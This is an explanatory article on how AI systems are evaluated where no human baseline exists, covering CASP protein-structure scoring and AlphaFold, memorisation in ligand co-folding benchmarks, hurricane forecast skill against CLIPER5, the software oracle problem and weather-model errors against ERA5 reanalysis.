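# How success is defined for AI tasks that have no human performance to compare against

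## What does human performance normally supply, and what can replace it?

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) compare a system with people. Researchers give it questions that people have answered, or ask people to grade its work, and count a score close to the human one as success. This does not work for tasks where no person can produce the answer or recognise it on sight, such as predicting the folded shape of a protein that nobody has measured or the stability of a crystal that nobody has made. Developers still need a quantity for the system to improve and a way to check its results. Structural biologists, meteorologists, chip designers, materials scientists and mathematicians have had to devise their own, in some cases long before machine learning reached their fields, and their tests have sometimes misled them.

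A protein called Af1503 illustrates the difficulty. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which largely determine what they do. Af1503 is a receptor in the cell membrane of a heat-loving microbe, and Andrei Lupas's department at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology wanted to determine its structure. By 2010 the group had crystals and a record of how they scatter X-rays, but Lupas (2020), in *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*, reported that every attempt to turn the record into a structure had failed. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. A crystallographer needs both to work out where the atoms are. One method of supplying the missing phases, molecular replacement, takes approximate phases from a model of a similar shape. If the model is nearly right,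 the resulting map shows features that the model lacked, and the crystallographer can correct the model step by step, but the map stays unreadable if the model is far off.

Lupas's group had no model that was close enough. In 2020 it entered the protein in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Experimenters share details of structures they have not yet released, the organisers publish only the amino-acid sequences, groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors score them. This is called a blind test because groups submit their predictions before the answer is public. AlphaFold 2, a system from the London company DeepMind, produced a model of Af1503 that worked, and Lupas's group fitted its old data to the model within half an hour. The model scored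 81.67 on a scale from 0 to 100 for closeness to the final structure, while the best from other groups scored about 55.

Inspection alone could not show that the AlphaFold model was right, since a model that scores 55 also looks like a protein on a screen. Ten-year-old X-ray data confirmed it, and the entrants had worked only from the sequence. The test was somewhat circular, because the group used AlphaFold's model to solve the structure against which the model was then scored, and phases taken from a model can bias the result towards that model. But with a badly wrong model, the group could not have interpreted the data at all.

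AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each position in the chain, which is an informative but fallible check on the prediction. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data. Where confidence was above 90 out of 100, the median error was 0.6 ångström (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5), but 10% of those positions were off by more than 2. Measured structures have limits too, since matching positions differ by a median of 0.3 ångström when crystallographers solve the same protein in two different crystal forms. In one case, the prediction disagreed with the experimental map where the map was blurred, possibly because the protein takes several shapes there and AlphaFold had found one of the less common ones.

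### Three jobs that people do

In ordinary AI evaluation, people supply example answers, set the standard for a good result, and judge the results. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people did all three. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task pairs a request with a finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, which serves as both the example answer and the standard to beat. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled human and AI products, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system at the time, matched or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons.

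The human judges in this set-up agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a human standard can be imprecise. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered using stronger models as the baseline once AI systems outperform the professionals. That would leave open who judges the work, and they still recommended human experts over their own automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

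*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to compare AI systems with humans. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. On a task that nobody can do, this sample would score at about the level of guessing, so a system's lead over it would be weak evidence that the system performed well.

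Guidelines for reporting evaluations already allow for tasks that have no human baseline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has separate entries for how evaluators established the correct answers, which humans they used for comparison, and who the human judges were. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards up to 15 points for reporting human performance and uses "n/a" where no human can complete the task. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) go further in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They say a developer who has no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

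### Objectives, acceptance tests and proxies

The distinction between an objective and an acceptance test matters more when there is no human performance to compare against. An objective is the quantity that developers train or run a system to improve, and an acceptance test is the check that a result must pass before people rely on it. For instance, a chip-placement program may minimise an estimate built from wire length, density and congestion, while the chip's makers accept or reject the finished design on its power use, speed and area.

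The other distinction is between ground truth and a proxy. Ground truth is the measured or proved answer that people compare a result with, such as the path a hurricane took when they check a forecast of that path. A proxy is a quantity that is easier to obtain and is used in place of the one that matters, such as a crystal's calculated energy when the question is whether a laboratory can make the crystal.

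A competent human judge limits the damage from confusing progress on an objective with a useful result. A lawyer who reads a brief will notice if it meets every item on a checklist and still makes no sense. Where no one can tell that a result is useless, a system can keep improving on its objective long after its results have stopped becoming more useful.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

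How soon the measure stops tracking success depends on the kind of errors it contains. An acceptance test that differs from the objective gives some protection, because the system has had no chance to exploit that test's errors. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

### What can stand in for people

Five substitutes recur across these fields, and they do not all do the same job.

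| Substitute | Job it can take over | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later measurement | Example answers, judging | A storm's observed path, compared with the forecast | The measurement has errors, and it may come late or never |
| Simulation | Example answers, judging | A quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy | The calculation leaves out part of reality, often the effects of temperature |
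| Best earlier algorithm | Scale | The strongest existing program for laying out a chip | A weak or badly tuned rival makes any result look good |
| Formal proof | Judging | A program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules | The statement proved may not be the one people had in mind |
| Agreement among a system's own answers | Judging, weakly | The same question put in several wordings | Answers can agree and all be wrong |

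Hurricane forecasts are judged against a later measurement and against a deliberately simple rival forecast. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where the storm's centre will be at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, analysts draw a "best track" for each storm, and a forecast's error is the distance between the predicted position and the position on that track. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average Atlantic errors for 2025 as 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days.

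Those distances alone cannot tell a reader whether the forecasts were good, since some storms move more predictably than others. The Center therefore runs a model called CLIPER5, which uses only the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms and has no information about the present state of the atmosphere. Its error stands for "no skill". If e_b is the error of this baseline and e_f the error of the forecast, then

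skill (%) = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

At 12 hours the official forecasts had a skill of 52%, which implies a baseline error of roughly 42 nautical miles. At 48 hours the skill was 72%. So the forecasters improved more on the baseline at 48 hours than at 12, although their errors were larger.

Both the baseline and the best track are imperfect. Some critics say CLIPER5 is a poor gauge of how hard a season was to forecast. The Center checked its records for 1990 to 2009 and found that the baseline's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at five days. The best track is a smoothed line that analysts draw partly by judgement, and it can lie five to ten miles from where a hurricane's eye plainly was at a given hour. That gap hardly matters for a five-day forecast, but it is a noticeable share of the 20-nautical-mile average error in a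 12-hour forecast.

### The oracle problem

Software testers met the same difficulty decades ago. To test a program, one runs it on some input and checks the output, which requires an "oracle", a way of telling whether the output is right. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. People often write a program because they do not know the answer, so they have no list of correct outputs to test it against.

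In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define a test oracle as a function that marks a program's behaviour as acceptable or not. It may be partial, with no verdict for some cases. They define ground truth as an ideal oracle that covers every case and is always right, which they concede is unknowable except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle can have one property without the other. A test suite that a faulty program can pass is unsound, and a rule that accepts only statements with a known proof is incomplete, since it rejects true statements that nobody has proved yet.

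Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, relied on a formal specification of what the program should do. Another 245 derived an oracle from existing information, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between its outputs, and 76 looked only for obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle, so a person has to check the outputs and researchers can only reduce that work. For the harder AI tasks, no person can do this checking. Most of the substitutes in the table have a counterpart in these groups. Formal proof works from a specification, while the best earlier algorithm and agreement among answers are derived oracles.

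Even then, people may be able to act as a partial oracle. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that an expert who cannot pick the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may not know what a patient has but be sure it is not heart disease. These judgments can be enough to estimate a system's accuracy. Suppose each question has K options and the expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. A system that is right with probability a will choose the ruled-out option with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), so a can be estimated from how often it does so. With four options, a system that chooses the ruled-out one 10% of the time is right about 70% of the time. The method's weakness is that it relies on the expert choosing at random. If experts rule out only the most obvious errors, which a good system seldom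 makes, the estimate will be too high.

### How far people are really absent

In several of these fields, people do the task for a living. Engineers lay out chips, so a new placement program's layouts can be compared with theirs. Hurricane track forecasts are scored against the storm's actual path, whether they come from forecasters or models. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the Hurricane Center's official track forecasts were better than those of nearly every model. The exception was Google DeepMind's, which was slightly ahead from 12 to 72 hours. By early September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model led both the official forecast and all other public guidance on storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. However, the official forecasts are only partly human, because forecasters consult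 the output of many models, including AI models since 2025.

*Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* found that fully automatic predictions of RNA and DNA shapes had improved but were still worse than those guided by human experts, who were themselves making more use of automatic methods.

People fold proteins much better when they have measurements to work from. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes a trial with players of Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins by hand. For one protein from an earlier CASP round, players who started from computer predictions alone could not get near the true shape. Players reached it when the organisers gave them a density map, a blurred three-dimensional image from an electron microscope, because the map let them tell which fold was right.

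*Predicting the synthesizability of crystalline inorganic materials* compared a program called SynthNN with 20 materials scientists, who had to pick out the 9 formulas in a list of 100 that chemists had actually made. SynthNN found 6 of the 9, with 1.5 times the precision of the best expert, which implies that the best expert found 4. Trained chemists can therefore make guesses that can be scored, but the correct answers came from a database of crystals that laboratories have reported making. The other 91 formulas were artificial ones that do not appear in the database. Some of them may be possible to make, and neither the chemists nor the program could find that out from the formula.

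## How can a protein structure be scored before anyone knows the answer, and what did the scores miss?

A few people usually know the protein's structure already, or will within months. CASP, the competition in which AlphaFold 2 produced its model of Af1503, uses the time between when a laboratory works out a structure and when it publishes it.

CASP (2026) describes the seventeenth round, in which experimenters offered structures that they expected to make public before September 2026. The organisers posted the amino-acid sequences from late April until the end of July. For complexes of several chains, they first withheld the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain) and released it in a second stage. Automatic servers typically had about three days to respond, and groups with people working on the models had longer. A group could submit five models of a target and had to name one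 as its first choice.

Some rules guard against less obvious ways of doing well. Nobody may assess a category in which they compete. The assessors may add their own measures, so groups cannot know every measure in advance. Where possible, the assessors also apply the previous round's criteria to show how much of a change in the results comes from a change in the scoring.

The organisers have less control over the sample, because they depend on which structures laboratories are solving. For CASP16, in 2024, 56 experimental groups proposed 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. Of the 101 targets the assessors judged, 48 came from X-ray crystallography and 49 from cryo-electron microscopy, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026). The sample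 excludes proteins that nobody can yet measure, so the results are weak evidence about them.

### From coordinates to a number

The best-known CASP score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as a rigid body and counts the residues (the amino acids in the chain) that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, looking each time for the placement that brings the most residues within the limit. If P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on, then

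GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8 scores (60 + 80 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 81.25, about the same as AlphaFold 2's model of Af1503. A residue 9 ångströms out of place lowers the score by the same amount as one 50 ångströms out. CASP also uses a stricter version, GDT_HA, which halves the four distances.

GDT_TS depends on an overall fit, so it can penalize a single wrong angle harshly. Suppose a protein has two halves of 100 residues each, joined by a hinge. A model gets both halves exactly right, but its hinge angle is so wrong that when one half fits, the other lies more than 8 ångströms from its correct position. The model scores 50, the same as a model in which one half is right and the other is nonsense.

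A second score, lDDT ("local distance difference test"), needs no superposition. For each atom, the scorer lists the atoms of other residues within 15 ångströms of it in the measured structure, then finds what share of these distances the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four shares. In the hinge example, lDDT stays near its maximum because few of the distances it checks connect the two halves. Without a separate check, a mirror image of the protein also gets a perfect score, because all its distances are the same.

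Both scores require the measured structure, so neither can be computed for a new protein. For such a protein, AlphaFold's confidence score for each position, pLDDT, estimates the lDDT that the position would get. The developers trained the network to make this estimate on proteins with known structures, where its output could be scored against the true structure.

CASP16 tested how well such estimates can choose between models. The MassiveFold team generated about 8,000 models for each of many targets, and other groups had to pick out the best. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes this task as new to that round. For single proteins, AlphaFold 2's own estimates did well. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the model with the highest estimate was typically only about 0.02 lDDT points (on a scale from 0 to 1) worse than the best one in the set. The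 models chosen by the best independent methods were about 0.05 worse. Choosing was much harder for complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model AlphaFold 3 ranked first was the best of its five for 25% of targets, compared with 20% for a random choice. One group, PEZYFoldings, reached 58%.

### What AlphaFold 2 was trained to do

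AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly to reduce a loss that differs from all of these scores. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls it frame-aligned point error. For each residue in turn, the program aligns the prediction with the measured structure so that the residue has the same position and orientation in both. It then measures how far the other atoms are from their measured positions, caps each distance at 10 ångströms, and averages the distances over all atoms and residues.

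This suits training better than GDT_TS would, because the average changes slightly whenever an atom moves slightly, so the training procedure can calculate which way to adjust the network. GDT_TS changes only when a residue crosses one of four limits. The loss also penalises mirror images. DeepMind added smaller terms, including one for the accuracy of the confidence estimates and another, used late in training, for impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

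The objective and the acceptance test differed in form, but both rewarded closeness to measured coordinates. The blind targets provided most of the protection. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was just under 1 ångström over the best-fitting 95% of residues, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. The median GDT_TS of the best models for each target rose above 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a small further gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024, and they think experimental uncertainty now limits further gains for most single proteins.

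### CASP16 and the first results of CASP17

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that for every target with a single domain (a part of a protein that folds as a compact unit), at least one model had the right overall fold. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that this success applies mainly to proteins with at least a distant relative whose structure is known.

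Some of the remaining failures may be due to the way the score works. Of the 21 units whose best model scored below 90, only three came from targets of fewer than 500 residues, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues name size as the biggest factor in low accuracy. But GDT_TS does not adjust for length. A small angle error in the middle of a chain moves the far end further out of place when the chain is longer, so a large protein can score lower than a small one even if its parts are predicted at least as well.

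Complexes, however, were harder to predict. A preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. According to the published version, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of all targets to high accuracy. Predictions were worst for complexes of an antibody with its antigen, the molecule it binds. When two proteins have evolved together, changes in one tend to go with changes in the other. Programs such as AlphaFold use these paired changes to infer where the proteins touch, but an antibody and a virus protein have no such shared history.

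Five of the eight antibody targets were difficult by the assessors' criteria. ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold 2, produced no acceptable model for any of them. The best group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on five, mostly by using an older approach called docking, in which programs try billions of ways of placing one protein against the other and then refine the most promising. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 had just had too few attempts. They generated 5,000 models per target with it and used its confidence score to rank them. The pool contained good models for five of the eight targets, but the score ranked a good model first for only two.

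The assessors concede that eight targets are too few to prove that docking is the better method. Those were the category's only new cases in two years, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day.

The assessors also found that the usual scoring could hide an important failure: a model could get a good average with the antibody attached to the wrong part of the virus. Antibody targets often contain several chains of both the antibody and the antigen, and the contacts within the antibody are large and easy to predict, which raises the average. For these targets, the assessors therefore scored only the contacts between antibody and antigen.

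They also closed a loophole. In the stage where groups did not know the stoichiometry, the standard program matched each chain of the true structure to its best counterpart in the model and ignored whatever was left over. A group unsure how two proteins fit together could have put several alternatives into one model and got credit for the best. The new procedure also runs the comparison in the other direction, from each contact in the model to the true structure, and takes the lower of the two averages, so surplus wrong contacts now lower the score.

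Scores may improve from one round to the next only because the targets were easier, the same problem that the Hurricane Center handles with CLIPER5. For complexes other than antibodies, the best group's average on DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of contacts between chains, rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.59 in 2024. But ColabFold's average rose by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.47. When Zhang and colleagues matched targets of similar difficulty, the average of the best models for each target rose from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). A second analysis, which resampled the 2022 targets to resemble those of 2024, supported real progress, and they described the progress overall as "moderate".

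CASP17 was designed to test these weaknesses. The organisers made immune complexes a separate category and asked laboratories for viral proteins, large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives. CASP had registered 269 groups by June 2026, and the results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several tasks, including single chains, stoichiometry and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their outputs.

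This news comes from the supercomputer centre itself and consists only of ranks. A first place in immune complexes does not show that the field has overcome its main weakness, because kozakovvajda also came first in 2024 and still failed on three of eight targets.

### Domains scored apart

CASP often divides a protein into "evaluation units" and scores each separately, which addresses the complaint that GDT_TS penalizes a wrong hinge angle too heavily. In the example above, each half would now score 100. But the angle between the halves would no longer affect the score, even though it may determine whether a cleft between them is open or shut.

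In CASP16, the assessors kept neighbouring domains together only if most groups could predict their relative orientation, so arrangements that most groups got wrong tended to drop out of the scoring. This probably had little effect in that round. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 42 complete chains among the 54 scored units, and where the assessors did divide a protein, all but two of the links between domains were likely to be flexible, so those domains had no single correct orientation.

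Wrong arrangements appear in cases where the scoring can detect them. One target was a ring-like complex of six copies of HtrA, an enzyme from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. Many models scored about 0.6 on DockQ, a fair result, but only about 0.5 on TM-score, which rates the overall shape from 0 to 1. They got most of the contacts within each group of three copies roughly right but the contacts between the two groups wrong. The real complex has a large hole in the middle, possibly to trap the molecules that the enzyme cuts up, while AlphaFold tends to produce compact shapes.

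The reverse also happens. For a complex of the human protein LRRK2, the Yang laboratory modelled only the stretch of about 150 residues that touches the partner. Its model scored by far the best on contacts but below average on overall shape, because most of the protein was missing. Which score should count depends on what a biologist wants the model for.

AlphaFold's second confidence measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far one residue would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned on another residue. Two domains can each have a high pLDDT while a high predicted aligned error between them indicates that their relative position is very uncertain.

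### One structure for a moving molecule

Many proteins work by changing shape, and a score against one measured structure penalizes every other shape. CASP16 included an arenavirus spike protein in both its open and closed forms. The groups knew they had to predict two shapes, but most of their models for both resembled the open one.

The assessors counted five of ten targets with several distinct shapes as partial successes. Only one target had an accurate model of a shape that was not already known, and related structures existed even for that one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the state of the art in this area "still very poor". They also note that a model marked as wrong may show a real shape that no experiment has yet observed. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* suggests this may be true of one viral protein, in which most groups predicted a helix where the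 experiment found a loose loop.

For molecules that never settle into one shape, there may be no single list of coordinates to compare a prediction with. CASP16 asked for up to 1,000 shapes of a flexible linker between two parts of a bacterial protein, with the share of time the linker spends in each. The assessors calculated the X-ray scattering and magnetic resonance data that each predicted mixture of shapes would produce, then compared the results with real measurements. None of the 35 submissions closely matched both sets of data. The submissions that best fitted the X-ray scattering data did not rank high on the magnetic resonance data, so if the contest had been scored on only one experiment, the winner would have depended on which one was used.

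In a related challenge, groups had to predict how water and ions gather around an RNA molecule, and two independent cryo-microscopy studies had measured it. The agreement between the studies gave an estimate of the highest score that any prediction could reach, a method other fields could copy. The predictions scored well below that estimate, though the assessors list several possible reasons other than bad simulation.

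### Close, but physically impossible

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. A prediction usually counts as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms is below some limit, often 2 ångströms.

A predicted ligand position can pass this test and still be physically impossible. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2024) measured how often this happens, using a program that checks whether bond lengths and angles are plausible, whether rings that should be flat are flat, whether the molecule has the right handedness and whether it overlaps the protein. DiffDock, a leading machine-learning method at the time, placed 38% of ligands in a set of recent complexes within 2 ångströms of their true positions, but only 12% of ligands were that close and also passed the checks. Adding the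 checks lowered the success rates of two conventional docking programs by only a few percentage points, because their scoring formulas already penalise overlaps and strain.

Most of these checks need no measured structure, so they can be run on a prediction before anyone knows the answer. They form what software testers call a partial oracle. Failing a check is good evidence that something is wrong, but a prediction can pass them all and still have the ligand in the wrong place. A short calculation that relaxes the strained atoms made many of the invalid predictions acceptable.

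AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein and ligand together (co-folding), did far better. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 76% of the model's predictions on the PoseBusters set fell within 2 ångströms. The ligand had the wrong handedness in 4.4% of predictions, although the input specifies the correct one.

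The limit of 2.5 ångströms that computational groups used at CASP16 may be too loose. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that it would satisfy a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and they suggest 1 ångström instead. AlphaFold 3's median error on the CASP16 ligands was just over 1 ångström, so about half of its predictions met this stricter limit.

Position is also a proxy, because drug designers mostly care about how tightly the molecule binds. The CASP16 predictions of binding strength were poor, with a correlation of 0.42 between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 would be perfect. The organisers then gave the groups the measured structures and asked them to try again. The predictions did not improve, so errors in position cannot have been the main obstacle.

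### Familiar answers in a blind test

A blind test stops groups from looking up the answer, but they may still have seen something very similar. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied the main CASP16 ligand sets, which were previously unpublished. However, the proteins were well-known drug targets, and laboratories had already published structures of them with similar compounds. Only one target involved a new class of compound.

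Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues measured the effect in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025). Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, so by the usual rule there was no leakage. The researchers sorted the complexes by how closely the binding site and the ligand's position resembled anything in the training data. All four systems did well on complexes that closely resembled the training data, but their success rates fell steeply as the resemblance decreased. The researchers concluded that the systems largely memorise how ligands bind.

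A date limit is therefore too weak a safeguard, since a structure can be new to the database and still be nearly a copy of an old one. (Materials scientists face the same problem when they decide whether a predicted crystal is new.) A system that does well on near relatives of known structures can still be useful, because much of drug design consists of improving compounds for a protein whose structure is known. But a chemist with an unusual protein can't tell from an average over a mixed test set how well a system will do on it.

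Another way to look for memorisation is to change the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the sequence of an enzyme at the site where it binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version they replaced the residues there with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky side chains fill the pocket. Four co-folding systems, including AlphaFold 3, mostly still placed the ATP where it had been, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

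No laboratory had measured these altered proteins, so the test's right answer comes from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is debatable for glycine, because some contacts with the protein's backbone could remain. It is more convincing for the filled pocket, because two atoms cannot occupy the same place. The finding also fits what the CASP16 assessors saw in single proteins. After an experimenter cut a viral protein short, the remaining piece refolded, but most models still showed the shape the piece would have had in the full chain.

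In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced that its system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a demanding benchmark of generalisation to unfamiliar cases. In August, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with ligands, which provide fresh test material (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

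General-purpose language models have made leakage a concern again. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions a recent benchmark in which such models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. The original entrants worked blind, but the answers have since been public for many years. A model trained on the internet and biological databases may have memorized them, which is how Ouyang explains the result. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not.

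One remedy is to collect cases that are certainly new and unlike the old ones. To test whether language models can continue a protein's sequence, Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gathered 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, each sharing less than half of its sequence with any earlier protein. The latest Claude models could still predict the next amino acid, which rules out recall of those particular proteins. The study did not test whether the models could predict how the proteins fold.

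### The answer key is a model too

Every score so far treats the deposited structure as the truth. But a crystallographer produces that structure by fitting a chain of atoms to a map of electron density, using some judgement where the map is faint.

Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared AlphaFold's predictions and the deposited structures with 102 density maps made without using the deposited models. The average correlation with the maps was 0.86 for the deposited structures and 0.56 for the predictions. Smoothly deforming the predictions to remove large-scale distortion raised their average to 0.67, so gradual warping accounted for part of the gap and local errors for much of the rest. The comparison somewhat favours the deposited structures, because crystallographers had fitted them to data from the same crystals. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a high GDT_TS does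 not make a prediction equal to a measurement.

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found that predictions agreed less well with measured structures whose own geometry was poor, which suggests that some apparent prediction errors were errors in the measurement. In the same round, an assessor compared how well the measured and predicted structures fitted the microscope maps, and suggested possible corrections to three of the measured ones.

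### Predictions that helped to solve structures

The best evidence for these predictions is that crystallographers can use them to solve new structures, as Lupas's group did with Af1503. A badly wrong prediction would be no help, and this evidence does not depend on GDT_TS or lDDT.

Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues tried this on a larger scale in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023), using X-ray data for 215 recently released structures. An automatic procedure started from AlphaFold predictions, rebuilt each model to fit the map, and used the rebuilt model to guide the next prediction. In 87% of cases, at least half of the residues ended up within 2 ångströms of the deposited structure.

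CASP now includes this kind of usefulness in its scoring. One of the nine measures in the CASP16 ranking of single proteins estimates how much a model would help solve the structure from X-ray data. It carries a sixth of the total weight, as much as GDT_HA. A measure of physical plausibility carries only a sixteenth. The assessors kept this weight low because the measure has little to do with how close a model is to the measured structure, and a higher weight would have changed the ranking. They noted that the winning groups often did poorly on it.

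Solving a crystal structure is still an undemanding test of a prediction in one respect, because the prediction only has to be good enough to start the process. Researchers then correct it using the experimental data. A drug designer without a crystal can't make that correction and has to rely on the predicted details of the binding site, which can be wrong even in a useful starting model.

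## Can an average error describe a good weather forecast?

Weather forecasters issue their forecasts every day without knowing the outcome. Once the weather has happened, someone still has to decide which forecast came closest to it, and a global forecast contains too many numbers to compare by eye. One version of GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces about 86 million values for every six-hour step, as Subich, Husain and colleagues noted in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025).

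Most evaluators start with the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. They subtract the outcome from the forecast at each point of a grid that covers the globe, square the differences, average them and take the square root:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Grid points lie closer together near the poles, so evaluators weight each one by the area it covers. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. Temperature errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees average 2 degrees, but their RMSE is √(28/4), or about 2.6.

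As with hurricane tracks, the average error needs a baseline, and meteorologists use two naive forecasts. Persistence assumes that the weather will stay as it is now. Climatology predicts the usual weather for the place and time of year. Persistence is hard to beat an hour ahead but poor after a few days, when climatology is harder to beat. If a model's error is no lower than climatology's, people could do as well by looking up historical averages.

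A physics-based model is a much stronger baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which uses equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Many meteorologists regard its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, as the best of its kind. AI models such as GraphCast instead learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. They make longer forecasts by using their own output as the next input.

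AI models soon had lower average errors than numerical models. Olivetti and Messori compared forecasts for 2020 in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* For wind speed ten metres above the ground, GraphCast had a global RMSE of 1.12 metres per second at three days ahead, compared with 1.29 for the numerical model HRES. At ten days, the figures were 2.89 and 3.01.

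A global average can hide large differences between places. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, broke down the errors of six AI models by country and found that, in forecasts two or more days ahead, errors were larger in richer countries. They treat this as unfairness in the models, but much of the difference may come from the weather. In Olivetti and Messori's comparison, GraphCast's five-day wind error was about twice as large outside the tropics as inside them, and the physics model had nearly the same pattern. Tropical weather varies less from day to day, and many rich countries lie outside the tropics. Comparing each country's error with its own climatology would help separate the two explanations.

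### The reference is partly a model's output

Evaluators have to estimate the weather between measurements, because nobody measures the atmosphere at a million evenly spaced points. ECMWF takes a recent short forecast from its physics model and adjusts it to fit new measurements, around 60 million of them according to ECMWF (2025). The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to past decades with one fixed version of the model. Most developers of AI weather models train and score their models against ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. Where measurements are sparse, ERA5 consists largely of the physics model's calculations.

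An AI model can therefore copy an error in ERA5 without hurting its score. In *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) note that ERA5 underestimates rainfall over the United States, so they scored their forecasts against weather stations.

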